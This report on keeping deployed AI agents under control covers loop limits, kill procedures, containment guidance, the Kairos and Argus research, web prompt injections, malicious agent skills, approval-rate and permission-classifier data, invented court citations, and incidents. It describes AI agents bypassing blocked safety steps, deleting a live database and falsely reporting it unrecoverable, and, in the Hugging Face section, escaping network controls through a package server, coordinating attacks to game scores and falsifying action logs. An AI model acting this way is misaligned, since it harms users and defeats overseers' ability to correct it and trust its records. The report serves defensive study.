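A step limit must be high enough for the longest legitimate task, so a stuck agent can waste many steps before reaching it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example and adds two checks that can trigger sooner, one for repeated calls and one for a state that has stopped changing. In the cost example above, stopping at the third step instead of the 50th would reduce the input from 2.55 million tokens to 12,000.

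*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a working version of the repeated-call check. The harness turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint, keeps the latest 20, and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added the check after agents repeatedly tried to read a file that didn't exist, a pattern the existing step counters were too coarse to catch.

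An agent sometimes has good reason to repeat a call, such as to check whether a parcel has arrived. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. The shop's refund attempts would meet this definition if the error message is the same each time. A new timestamp in the message would hide the loop, so the harness should remove such details before comparing results.

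A loop can also be hard to detect when the agent rewords its search each time. *AgentLoop* (2026) compares calls and results by similarity instead of requiring an exact match, then decides whether the agent should continue, answer or stop. This can catch reworded repetition, but the similarity threshold also makes it miss some loops and mistake some new steps for repeats.

Agents often repeat calls in tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found at least three identical calls in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. In one run, the agent tried to give up but kept repeating the call announcing that it was giving up.

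Stopping every agent that repeats itself would nevertheless end some runs that were going to succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted runs in which an agent took the same action in the same state for at least the third time:

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with such a repeat | Of those, failed | Of those, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 134 | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| MapReader | 100 | 64 | 61 | 3 |
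| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 44 | 7 |

A rule that ended each run at the third occurrence would have been wrong in 24 of 159 cases (15%) overall, and almost a third of the time on the household tasks. The same rule can therefore suit one job and be too strict for another, so the shop would have to test it on its own past tickets.

A gentler response is to warn the model before stopping it. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for genetic data processing, detects a repeated call and tells the model to write a summary instead. The warning ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran until they reached the call limit. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The result supports adding a warning while keeping a hard limit.

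None of these checks would stop the agent from refunding every order shipped that day. Each refund has a different order number and succeeds, so the calls don't look like a loop. A limit on refunds per ticket would stop it after the first few.

### Stopping an agent from outside

Limits inside the harness fail if the harness itself hangs or an attacker takes it over. The shop therefore also needs a way to stop the agent from outside. Ending the main process isn't enough, because Kubernetes may restart it, programs it started may keep running, and emails may still be waiting in a queue. A full stop might work like this:

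1. The policy engine refuses all new tool calls from the agent.
2. The platform suspends every process in the container and saves a copy of the agent's state.
3. Staff revoke the agent's credentials at the payment provider, mail server and order database.
4. The platform ends the suspended processes, including child processes, and prevents a restart.
5. Staff cancel queued emails, scheduled jobs and delayed retries.
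6. Staff compare payment records with tickets to find any refunds that went through.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a shorter automated sequence. The sequence saves the agent's memory, sessions and pending operations, attaches a policy that denies all access to the agent's AWS role, and then notifies dependent systems so they can switch to a fallback. The guidance warns against stopping the process without revoking the credentials, because the agent could restart with the same permissions. An agent that keeps running during the save can keep issuing refunds, so the list above suspends it first. The AWS policy also wouldn't revoke a key issued by an outside payment provider.

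Short-lived credentials limit the damage a runaway agent can do if nobody notices it. A credential that expires after ten minutes stops the agent only if the agent can't renew it itself. The shop could tie each credential to an open ticket and refuse to renew it once the ticket's time has run out. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has published a proposal for a credential broker that would keep agents from ever holding real credentials.

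Revoking an agent's permission works only if the system checks that permission when the agent acts. Ma and colleagues tested this with 112 scripted operations whose authorisation had expired, changed or become impossible to verify since the agent planned them. A version of their system that rechecked authorisation immediately before each operation rejected all 112, while a version that relied on the earlier authorisation rejected none.

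For human approval, the harness should likewise pause the task, show a member of staff the exact call, and apply the approval to that call only. In one of Ma and colleagues' payment tests, changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though 21 was within the permitted limit. A paused agent makes no model calls, so pausing also stops spending on them.

Killing an agent can corrupt data in systems that depend on it, according to a document hosted by NIST, the US standards agency. If the support agent stops after issuing a refund but before recording it, the next agent may issue the refund again. The document advises organisations to assess beforehand how each way of stopping an agent would harm the business, and to decide who may accept that harm.

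### The SANS and AWS containment plan

Guidance from SANS and AWS in September 2026 combines several of these measures. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, it recommends acting on four layers at once:

| Layer | Recommended action | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | The payment provider rejects the agent |
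| Network | Block outgoing traffic | The agent can't reach the mail server or the model |
| Tools | Disable tool access and freeze the agent's state | The harness carries out no further calls |
| Data | Restrict access and increase logging | The agent can't read orders, and staff get a fuller record |

The layers overlap on purpose, so if the payment provider takes several minutes to revoke a key, the network block can still prevent refunds. Acting on all four at once is faster than acting on them in sequence, but it could destroy evidence if the agent's state is lost before anyone saves it. The AWS procedure avoids this by saving the state first.

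A circuit breaker suspends the agent when it crosses a threshold, such as 30 refunds in an hour, without waiting for a person to confirm. AWS's *Agentic security* adds that only some behaviour calls for immediate containment, while the rest needs human judgement. The threshold is hard to choose for a new agent because the guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning the detection rules, and no such record exists yet. The shop could start with a fixed cap based on its busiest day.

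The AWS advice comes from practitioners, and AWS sells many of the services involved. It includes no measurements of how quickly the four layers stop an agent or how often a circuit breaker stops a healthy one. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, which would give deployers their own figures.

### How Kairos holds an action before it becomes final

All the controls described so far either allow an action immediately or prevent it. Transactional execution instead holds the action's effect while the agent continues working, then commits or discards it when more is known. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to agents.

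In one example, a coding agent follows a setup guide that tells it to install a small script that runs at every commit. Such scripts are common, so refusing them all would block useful work. Kairos lets the agent install the script in a temporary copy of the project. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server. Kairos blocks the connection and then discards the script.

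The agent runs in a microVM, and all its file changes and network traffic pass through a monitor on the host. The monitor therefore treats a tool call and a script the agent wrote in the same way. It decides each effect as follows:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that direct the effect, such as a recipient or web address, come from a trusted source, and the destination may receive the data, the monitor releases it.
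3. Otherwise the monitor defers the decision to a judge, which can be a person or a language model. The judge reads the user's task and the record of what the agent has done, but can't overturn a refusal.

How long the monitor can wait depends on the effect. It can apply a file change to a temporary copy, and it can hold an outgoing request and give the agent a placeholder result if the agent doesn't need the real answer. If the agent does need the answer, as when it fetches a web page, the judge has to decide before the request goes out.

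Later effects may depend on one that Kairos is already holding, so Kairos holds them together and resolves them as a group. It can't erase a discarded action from the agent's memory. Instead, it tells the agent that the action didn't happen, so that the agent doesn't build on it. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time.

### Results for Kairos

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three collections of prompt injection attacks. For the second and third, the results without protection come from the collections' publishers.

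| Test and agent model | Attack success, without → with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

Deferral made the system much more useful. When Kairos refused every doubtful effect instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks in runs without an attack, and attack success hardly changed. The fixed policy released 83% of the effects in those attack-free runs by itself, and the judge, also GPT-4.1, released all but one of the rest. That is a low error rate for a judge of out-of-scope actions, but the tasks were simple and the user requests were clear.

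Open-ended tasks were harder. On AgentDyn, agents kept 90% of their usual performance when they had to continue past one held effect, but only 62% when there were two or more. The AutoDojo attacker revised its injections after each failure, and most of its remaining successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. In these tasks, the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. A support agent that acts on customers' emails would have much the same weakness.

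These tests also leave out much of the system. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter instead of using the microVM. The results measure Kairos's decisions, not how well it rolls back real files. The researchers measured the delay separately, at about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per web request. The judge increased token use by 18% in harmless runs and 34% under attack. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

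Hempel and colleagues tested only injections, but they argue that holding effects works whatever causes the agent's behaviour, including a plain mistake. That is true of the mechanism, but the policy checks where a value came from and doesn't track how often the agent has used it. If the order number and amount come from the shop's database, Kairos would release the same refund ten times unless the shop added a rule against it. Kairos also lets traffic to the model provider through, so a looping agent could keep spending on model calls.

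### What rollback can't undo

Kairos can discard an effect only before releasing it. Afterwards, someone has to repair the damage with a new action, and some damage is permanent:

| Effect | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a file | Discard the temporary copy | Restore a backup, unless another program has already used the file |
| Change to an order record | Cancel the open transaction | Write a correction |
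| Refund | Hold the request | Ask the provider or the customer to return the money |
| Email | Hold the message | Send a correction, which doesn't unsend the first email |
| Data sent to an outsider | Hold the request | Nothing can guarantee that every copy is gone |
| Model call | Refuse it in advance | The provider has already charged for it |

Backups don't protect data if the agent can delete them too, as some incidents have shown. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends storing immutable backups where the agent's credentials don't work.

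If Kairos holds a refund and gives the agent a placeholder that reports success, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Kairos therefore settles the refund before any message based on the placeholder can be sent. The customer might wait a little longer but wouldn't receive a false confirmation.

The shop can make some retries harmless without rollback. Many payment providers let a client attach a unique key to a payment request. If the same key arrives again, the provider returns the original result. If the harness derives the key from the order and the approved refund, a lost confirmation no longer leads to a second payment. The model shouldn't generate the key, because it could produce a new one for each retry.

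### Losing protection after a failure

After one action is stopped, an agent may try another. In the earlier result from Ma and colleagues, agents often skipped a broken safety step and completed the task anyway. Limits and refusals also look like failures to an agent, so agents may work around them in the same way. If a fraud check stops responding, for example, the support agent might issue store credit through another tool that doesn't require the check.

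Ma and colleagues looked for ways to make agents more careful after a failure. In 1,296 runs with four models, whether the error message described the step as failed, incomplete or unknown made little consistent difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection much more often when failures were repeated, in 7 of 36 runs after one failure, 16 after up to two and 20 after up to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

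In the original experiment, agents skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs even when every service worked. A written instruction to scan a file before uploading it therefore can't replace a check that blocks the upload.

The researchers' system, Argus, attaches the requirement to the final action rather than to a particular sequence of tools. For example, a file upload needs proof that the current version of the file was scanned, whichever tool did the scan. If the agent changes the file, the proof expires. The agent can also submit a recovery plan, which Argus tests on copies and checks again before carrying it out.

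Ma and colleagues then compared three set-ups in 864 runs. Without enforcement, agents lost protection in 97 runs. With enforcement, they lost it in none of the 576 scheduled runs. That is what a correctly placed check should achieve, and the researchers had defined the protections for the 12 kinds of task in advance. The more useful comparison is between simply blocking an action and also telling the agent how to proceed safely. These are the results when the protective service failed:

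| Model | Completed safely, blocking only | Completed safely, with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (78%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

The benefit was smaller for Qwen Plus, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly every task with blocking alone. Argus accepted only 23 recovery plans in the experiment, so the improvement came from clear guidance as well as from checking plans. Similarly, agents in ActPlane's tests complied far more often when a refusal came with an explanation.

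When the shop's system refuses a refund, it should therefore return the unmet condition and a permitted next step, such as "no warehouse record; send this ticket to staff". The harness should count the refusal towards the ticket's step limit so that an agent ignoring the guidance still has to stop.

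## Deployed systems: measurements, surveys and incident reports

Laboratory tests show what an attack or a control can do under conditions that researchers choose. Deployers also need to know how these failures occur in ordinary use. The evidence for that consists of counts of recorded cases, which rarely include how much harm each one did, and incident reports, which describe how a failure happened but not how common it is. Both leave out failures that nobody noticed, which could easily include the support agent's undeserved refund.

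### Prompt injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. The search had three stages:

1. A program looked for phrases that are common in injections, such as requests to ignore instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each suspicious text and judged whether it belonged to the rest of the page.
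3. People reviewed the results.

Google needed the later stages because most of the simple detector's first matches were false alarms, as in the earlier arithmetic on rare attacks. Many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections as examples.

The remaining injections had quite different purposes:

| Purpose | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Prank | Makes an assistant change its tone |
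| Guidance | Asks AI summaries to include certain context |
| Search promotion | Tells assistants to recommend one business over others |
| Keeping AI agents away | Forbids reading the site, or sends the agent to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | A small number, with little sophistication |
| Destruction | Tells the agent to delete the user's files |

The page that never finishes loading is an injection meant to cause runaway behaviour. A check for repeated calls would miss it because the agent makes only one call, but a time limit would stop it.

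Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also didn't say whether it compared page counts or shares of each snapshot. If it compared counts, a larger February snapshot could explain part of the rise.

The attacks Google found were mostly crude. Few used the techniques security researchers had published in 2025, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. In laboratory tests by Chen and colleagues, injections taken from real websites succeeded at most 4% of the time in their original form, while revised versions succeeded 31–95% of the time. Google's findings suggest that an agent browsing the web in early 2026 would mostly have met injections like the originals. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking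 hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it found the same injection templates on several domains, which it interprets as a sign of organised tooling.

The study's search for known phrases misses attacks with unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. It also contains no private email, which is how an attacker would reach the shop. Google didn't measure whether any AI system read these pages or followed the instructions in them. The shop therefore can't use the study to estimate how many of its emails contain an attack. It could run the same three stages on its own mailbox, if its privacy rules allow staff to read the results.

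### Malicious skills in an agent marketplace

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a scan of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Most users get their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The scan found 314 malicious skills from one publisher. Gemini 3 Flash read each skill in full and summarised what it would do, regardless of what it claimed to do. By early February 2026 the model had analysed more than 3,016 skills.

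A single account published all 314 skills, about a tenth of those analysed, so this share doesn't measure how many publishers were criminals. VirusTotal found hundreds of skills with malicious characteristics overall, but some of these were merely careless, with excessive permissions or passwords left in the code. VirusTotal gives no error rate for the model, but it confirmed by other means that one of this publisher's skills led to malware.

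That skill claimed to provide financial data. No antivirus engine flagged its package, because the package contained almost no code. Its set-up instructions told the user to download and run another program, which antivirus engines did flag. The attack therefore partly targeted a person, unlike the hidden text in the shop's email. If the user runs the program by hand, the agent's policy engine never receives a tool call to check. If the agent runs it inside a sandbox, egress control could block the download, but the Windows version was on GitHub, which many coding agents are allowed to reach.

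Other counts of malicious skills in the same marketplace were close to VirusTotal's. The Hacker News (2026) reported 341 and noted that anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. OpenSourceMalware counted 353 and attributed almost 7,000 downloads to the publisher that VirusTotal had identified. These counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The downloads give some idea of exposure but don't show that anyone followed the instructions.

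ClawHub later added automatic scanning, including VirusTotal's. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that this scanning had not blocked between February and May 2026. One had evaded both of ClawHub's scanners. These findings show that publishers had begun to adapt to the scanning. Five is a minimum, since Unit 42 could count only the skills it recognised.

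### How often people approve an agent's requests

Several of the designs described earlier ask a person to approve doubtful actions. Anthropic has published figures on how users respond to approval requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command that could change something. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

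A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently do object when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

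The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no personal stake in the outcome, so professionals guarding their own data might do better. The lack of a stake is less likely to explain the decline within a session, because it was the same throughout.

This is a reason for the shop to send staff only a few requests, each with the facts that matter. A screen that shows the order, the amount and that the warehouse record is missing is more like a plan than like one command in a long series.

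### Which controls developers leave on

Claude Code's settings show which controls its users have in force, and they don't depend on anyone's memory as answers to a questionnaire would. According to Anthropic, in June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.
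- 62% had at some point switched off all requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with all requests switched off.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company that uses human approval as a control may therefore have less of it than its written procedures suggest. These figures cover one product, and coding agents ask for approval far more often than a support agent would. They also don't show whether the users with broad rules worked inside a sandbox, where such rules would do less harm.

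### A permission classifier in daily use

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier model decides on most of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic describes three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, since the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

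The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter returns yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks, the same model rereads the material and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because injections usually arrive in them.

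Its measured performance depends heavily on the test cases:

| Test cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| The clearly dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
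| 128 ambiguous system-administration scenarios, outside test | 81% | Not given here |

The second row is the most relevant to runaway behaviour because the actions came from real sessions. It is also the smallest set, with 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most misses the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

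The last row comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes a pressure test built around deliberately unclear permissions. The 81% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary work. It also partly reflects the decision to exempt file edits from the classifier, because many of the risky changes in the test were file edits.

The low rate of false blocks makes the system usable. At 0.4%, a session with 500 checked actions has about two unnecessary refusals. Each one disrupts little work, because the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks the user. This limit also keeps an agent from getting past the classifier by trying one variation after another.

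The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the paid testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. This comparison favours the classifier because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers did not know the project. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

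Data from real sessions point in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from users who had agreed to share their data. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither percentage is a rate for normal use.

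Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, it responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by trying to get full administrative control. The first case matches the earlier finding that agents try another method when one fails. Anthropic mentions no attacker in any of the three cases. Public incident lists rarely include such near misses because they caused no harm.

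This classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of authorisation, but the support agent's "user" is the customer, so the shop couldn't install it unchanged. The shop would have to give the classifier the written refund policy as the source of authority and pass it the email as untrusted content.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are the largest public record of AI hallucinations that someone relied on. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in cases where a party submitted material that an AI had invented, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. For each decision, Charlotin lists who used the AI, what was false and what the court did. In one entry from May 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over a single invented case.

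The number of entries has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had passed 1,300 by April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*. Vaquill (2026), a company blog, found 2,184 in October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The total has therefore grown by an average of about 155 entries a month since December, compared with about 53 decisions a month in 2025. Some of the growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin added later, and from judges and opposing lawyers who now know what to look for.

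According to the description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers court decisions, not all fake citations. It leaves out filings that a lawyer corrected in time, that a judge ignored without comment, or that nobody checked. It also doesn't give the total number of filings written with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time even though they retrieve real documents first. That range is an error rate for the tools themselves, whereas the database counts only errors that a court wrote about.

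Courts are also unusually likely to catch this kind of error, because the opposing side has a reason to check every citation and anyone with access to a legal database can look one up. The shop's customers have neither a similar incentive nor a similar database. A customer who receives an invented returns policy may never compare it with the real one, particularly if the invented policy is in her favour.

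UNC Law Library reports that a 2026 amendment to court rules requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can show whether a case exists, but not whether the filing describes it accurately.

### Four incidents from 2025 and 2026

Four shorter cases and one much larger one show how the failures develop in real products. The table summarises how each came to light.

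| Incident | Main failure | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Prompt injection | Outside researchers found the flaw | No known attack before the repair |
| Cursor's support bot, April 2025 | Hallucination | Customers compared its answers online | Days at most |
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | Runaway behaviour | The user discovered it | Soon afterwards |
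| Medicare portal files, June 2026 | Actions beyond the authorised scope | OpenAI learned of it in August | About two months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Runaway behaviour by many agents | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later linked its agents to it | Nine days until the link |

**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim showed that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and that Copilot might later read the email while answering an unrelated question and send internal information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions failed to stop the email. At the platform level, both of Copilot's actions were permitted, since the employee was allowed to read the files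 and the product was allowed to contact the address. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected. Blocking internal information from leaving once an outsider's text had influenced the answer would have limited the damage, even if the email was not detected as an attack.

**Cursor**, a company that makes a coding tool, used an AI bot to answer support emails. When a technical fault began logging customers out as they switched computers, the bot told them that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. The platform would have recorded only normal replies to the right customers. Customers discussed the supposed policy online, and some said they were cancelling, before a co-founder apologised and corrected the claim. The incident is almost the same as the shop's invented returns policy, except that customers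 disliked this policy and complained. A harness that inserts the current policy text from the company's records, or holds any reply about policy that the records don't support, would probably have prevented it.

**Replit** sells a coding agent that can also run the finished application. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database accepted the command because the agent's credentials were valid, and nothing enforced Lemkin's instruction, which existed only as text in the prompt. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. This hallucination could have made the loss permanent, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases,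 which keeps a mistaken deletion from reaching live data even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

**The Medicare case** mainly shows how delay weakens containment. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Revoking credentials and freezing the agent, the first steps in most containment plans, can't help much when nobody knows about the incident for two months. An egress rule could have blocked the connection if the agent's task didn't require the portal. If the task did require it, the useful control would have been a check by the portal on who may open which file.

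### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. It ran the models without the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, though it could fetch software packages from a shared internal server. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

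In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes a series of events that began with actions the agents were permitted to take. In May, agents in earlier training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package server, using the ordinary credentials that every agent had. A platform control would not have blocked this, since agents were allowed to write to that server. Later, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server, which had its own route to the internet. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly in July, OpenAI's network controls refused the connection, and the agent then got out through the package server. The weak point was a permitted destination, as it was when files left Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own address.

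The agents then used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, together with further flaws, to run programs on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The paper reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

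Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer string they needed, but they kept going for days with nothing to gain because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

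Something like hallucination and prompt injection also played a part. The agents acted on their mistaken belief about the scorer and took instructions from one another's messages. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Within six minutes, another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part, so the model's own judgement reduced the attack but did not prevent it.

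**What the platform recorded.** OpenAI's monitoring did raise alarms, and people looked into them:

| Date in 2026 | Signal at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed the agents' notes and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were not aware of its significance |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
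| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, closed the known flaws and restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of identities | OpenAI investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

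The 27 June alert illustrates the semantic gap. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a particular evaluation, but when an evaluation asks agents to attack software, scanning a network can look like part of the assigned task.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. According to SecurityBrief UK, language models picked out the significant signals from its security records, and analysis agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. Hugging Face therefore found the attack several days before OpenAI did. OpenAI, which was running the agents, linked them to the intrusion nine days after it began and about eight weeks after one of its teams first observed forbidden internet access. A separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems finally prompted its investigation.

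OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which did not cover these evaluations, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also says that the instructions and harness from its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this evaluation, and that its automatic reviewer of tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested.

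These tests were done in hindsight, after OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't report the monitors' false alarm rate. An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already investigated two alarms without permanently stopping the evaluations. Stopping the June run alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July. OpenAI would have had to keep the evaluations stopped until it understood what the agents had been doing.

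Simpler controls look at least as promising. A package server with no route to the internet would have closed the path the agents used. Separate credentials and no shared place to write would have made it harder for them to cooperate. A limit on effort, or an accepted way to report a task as impossible, would have given them much less reason to continue. OpenAI closed the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet through a different flaw by 8 July, so fixing flaws one at a time was too slow.

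On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape a container and take over its host. Running every workload in its own microVM would have helped, and OpenAI began requiring microVMs the next day. Red Hat's test with an unfiltered microVM suggests that they would not have closed the route through the package server.

**How far the accounts can be checked.** METR received no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, by making one command look like another. A deployer who expects to investigate an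 agent should therefore keep a record that the agent can't write to.

The independent evidence is strong on how the agents behaved, but it leaves a larger gap on why nobody stopped them despite the warnings. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal scope as starting on 26 June, but nearly everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, but it draws on OpenAI's own report.

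Since then, OpenAI has required responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the earlier practice, the evaluation kept running after the scanning alert of 27 June because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some research when an alert turns out to be false.

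## Who is responsible for each layer

Up to four companies can be involved in the shop's support agent. A cloud provider runs the machines, a model provider supplies the model, a software firm may build the harness, and the shop decides who gets a refund. If the agent pays out money it shouldn't, each company may be able to show that its own part worked as designed. Published guidance is fairly consistent on who looks after the machines, but it varies on who is responsible for prompt injection and rarely covers who is responsible for a false answer.

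### The cloud model and its limits

Cloud providers and their customers divide security according to who operates each component. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* covers the three usual arrangements. With rented infrastructure, the provider secures the building, the physical network and the host machines, while the customer secures the operating system and everything above it. With a managed platform, the provider also secures the operating system. With finished software, the customer secures only its data, user accounts, devices and settings. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls the provider's share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud.

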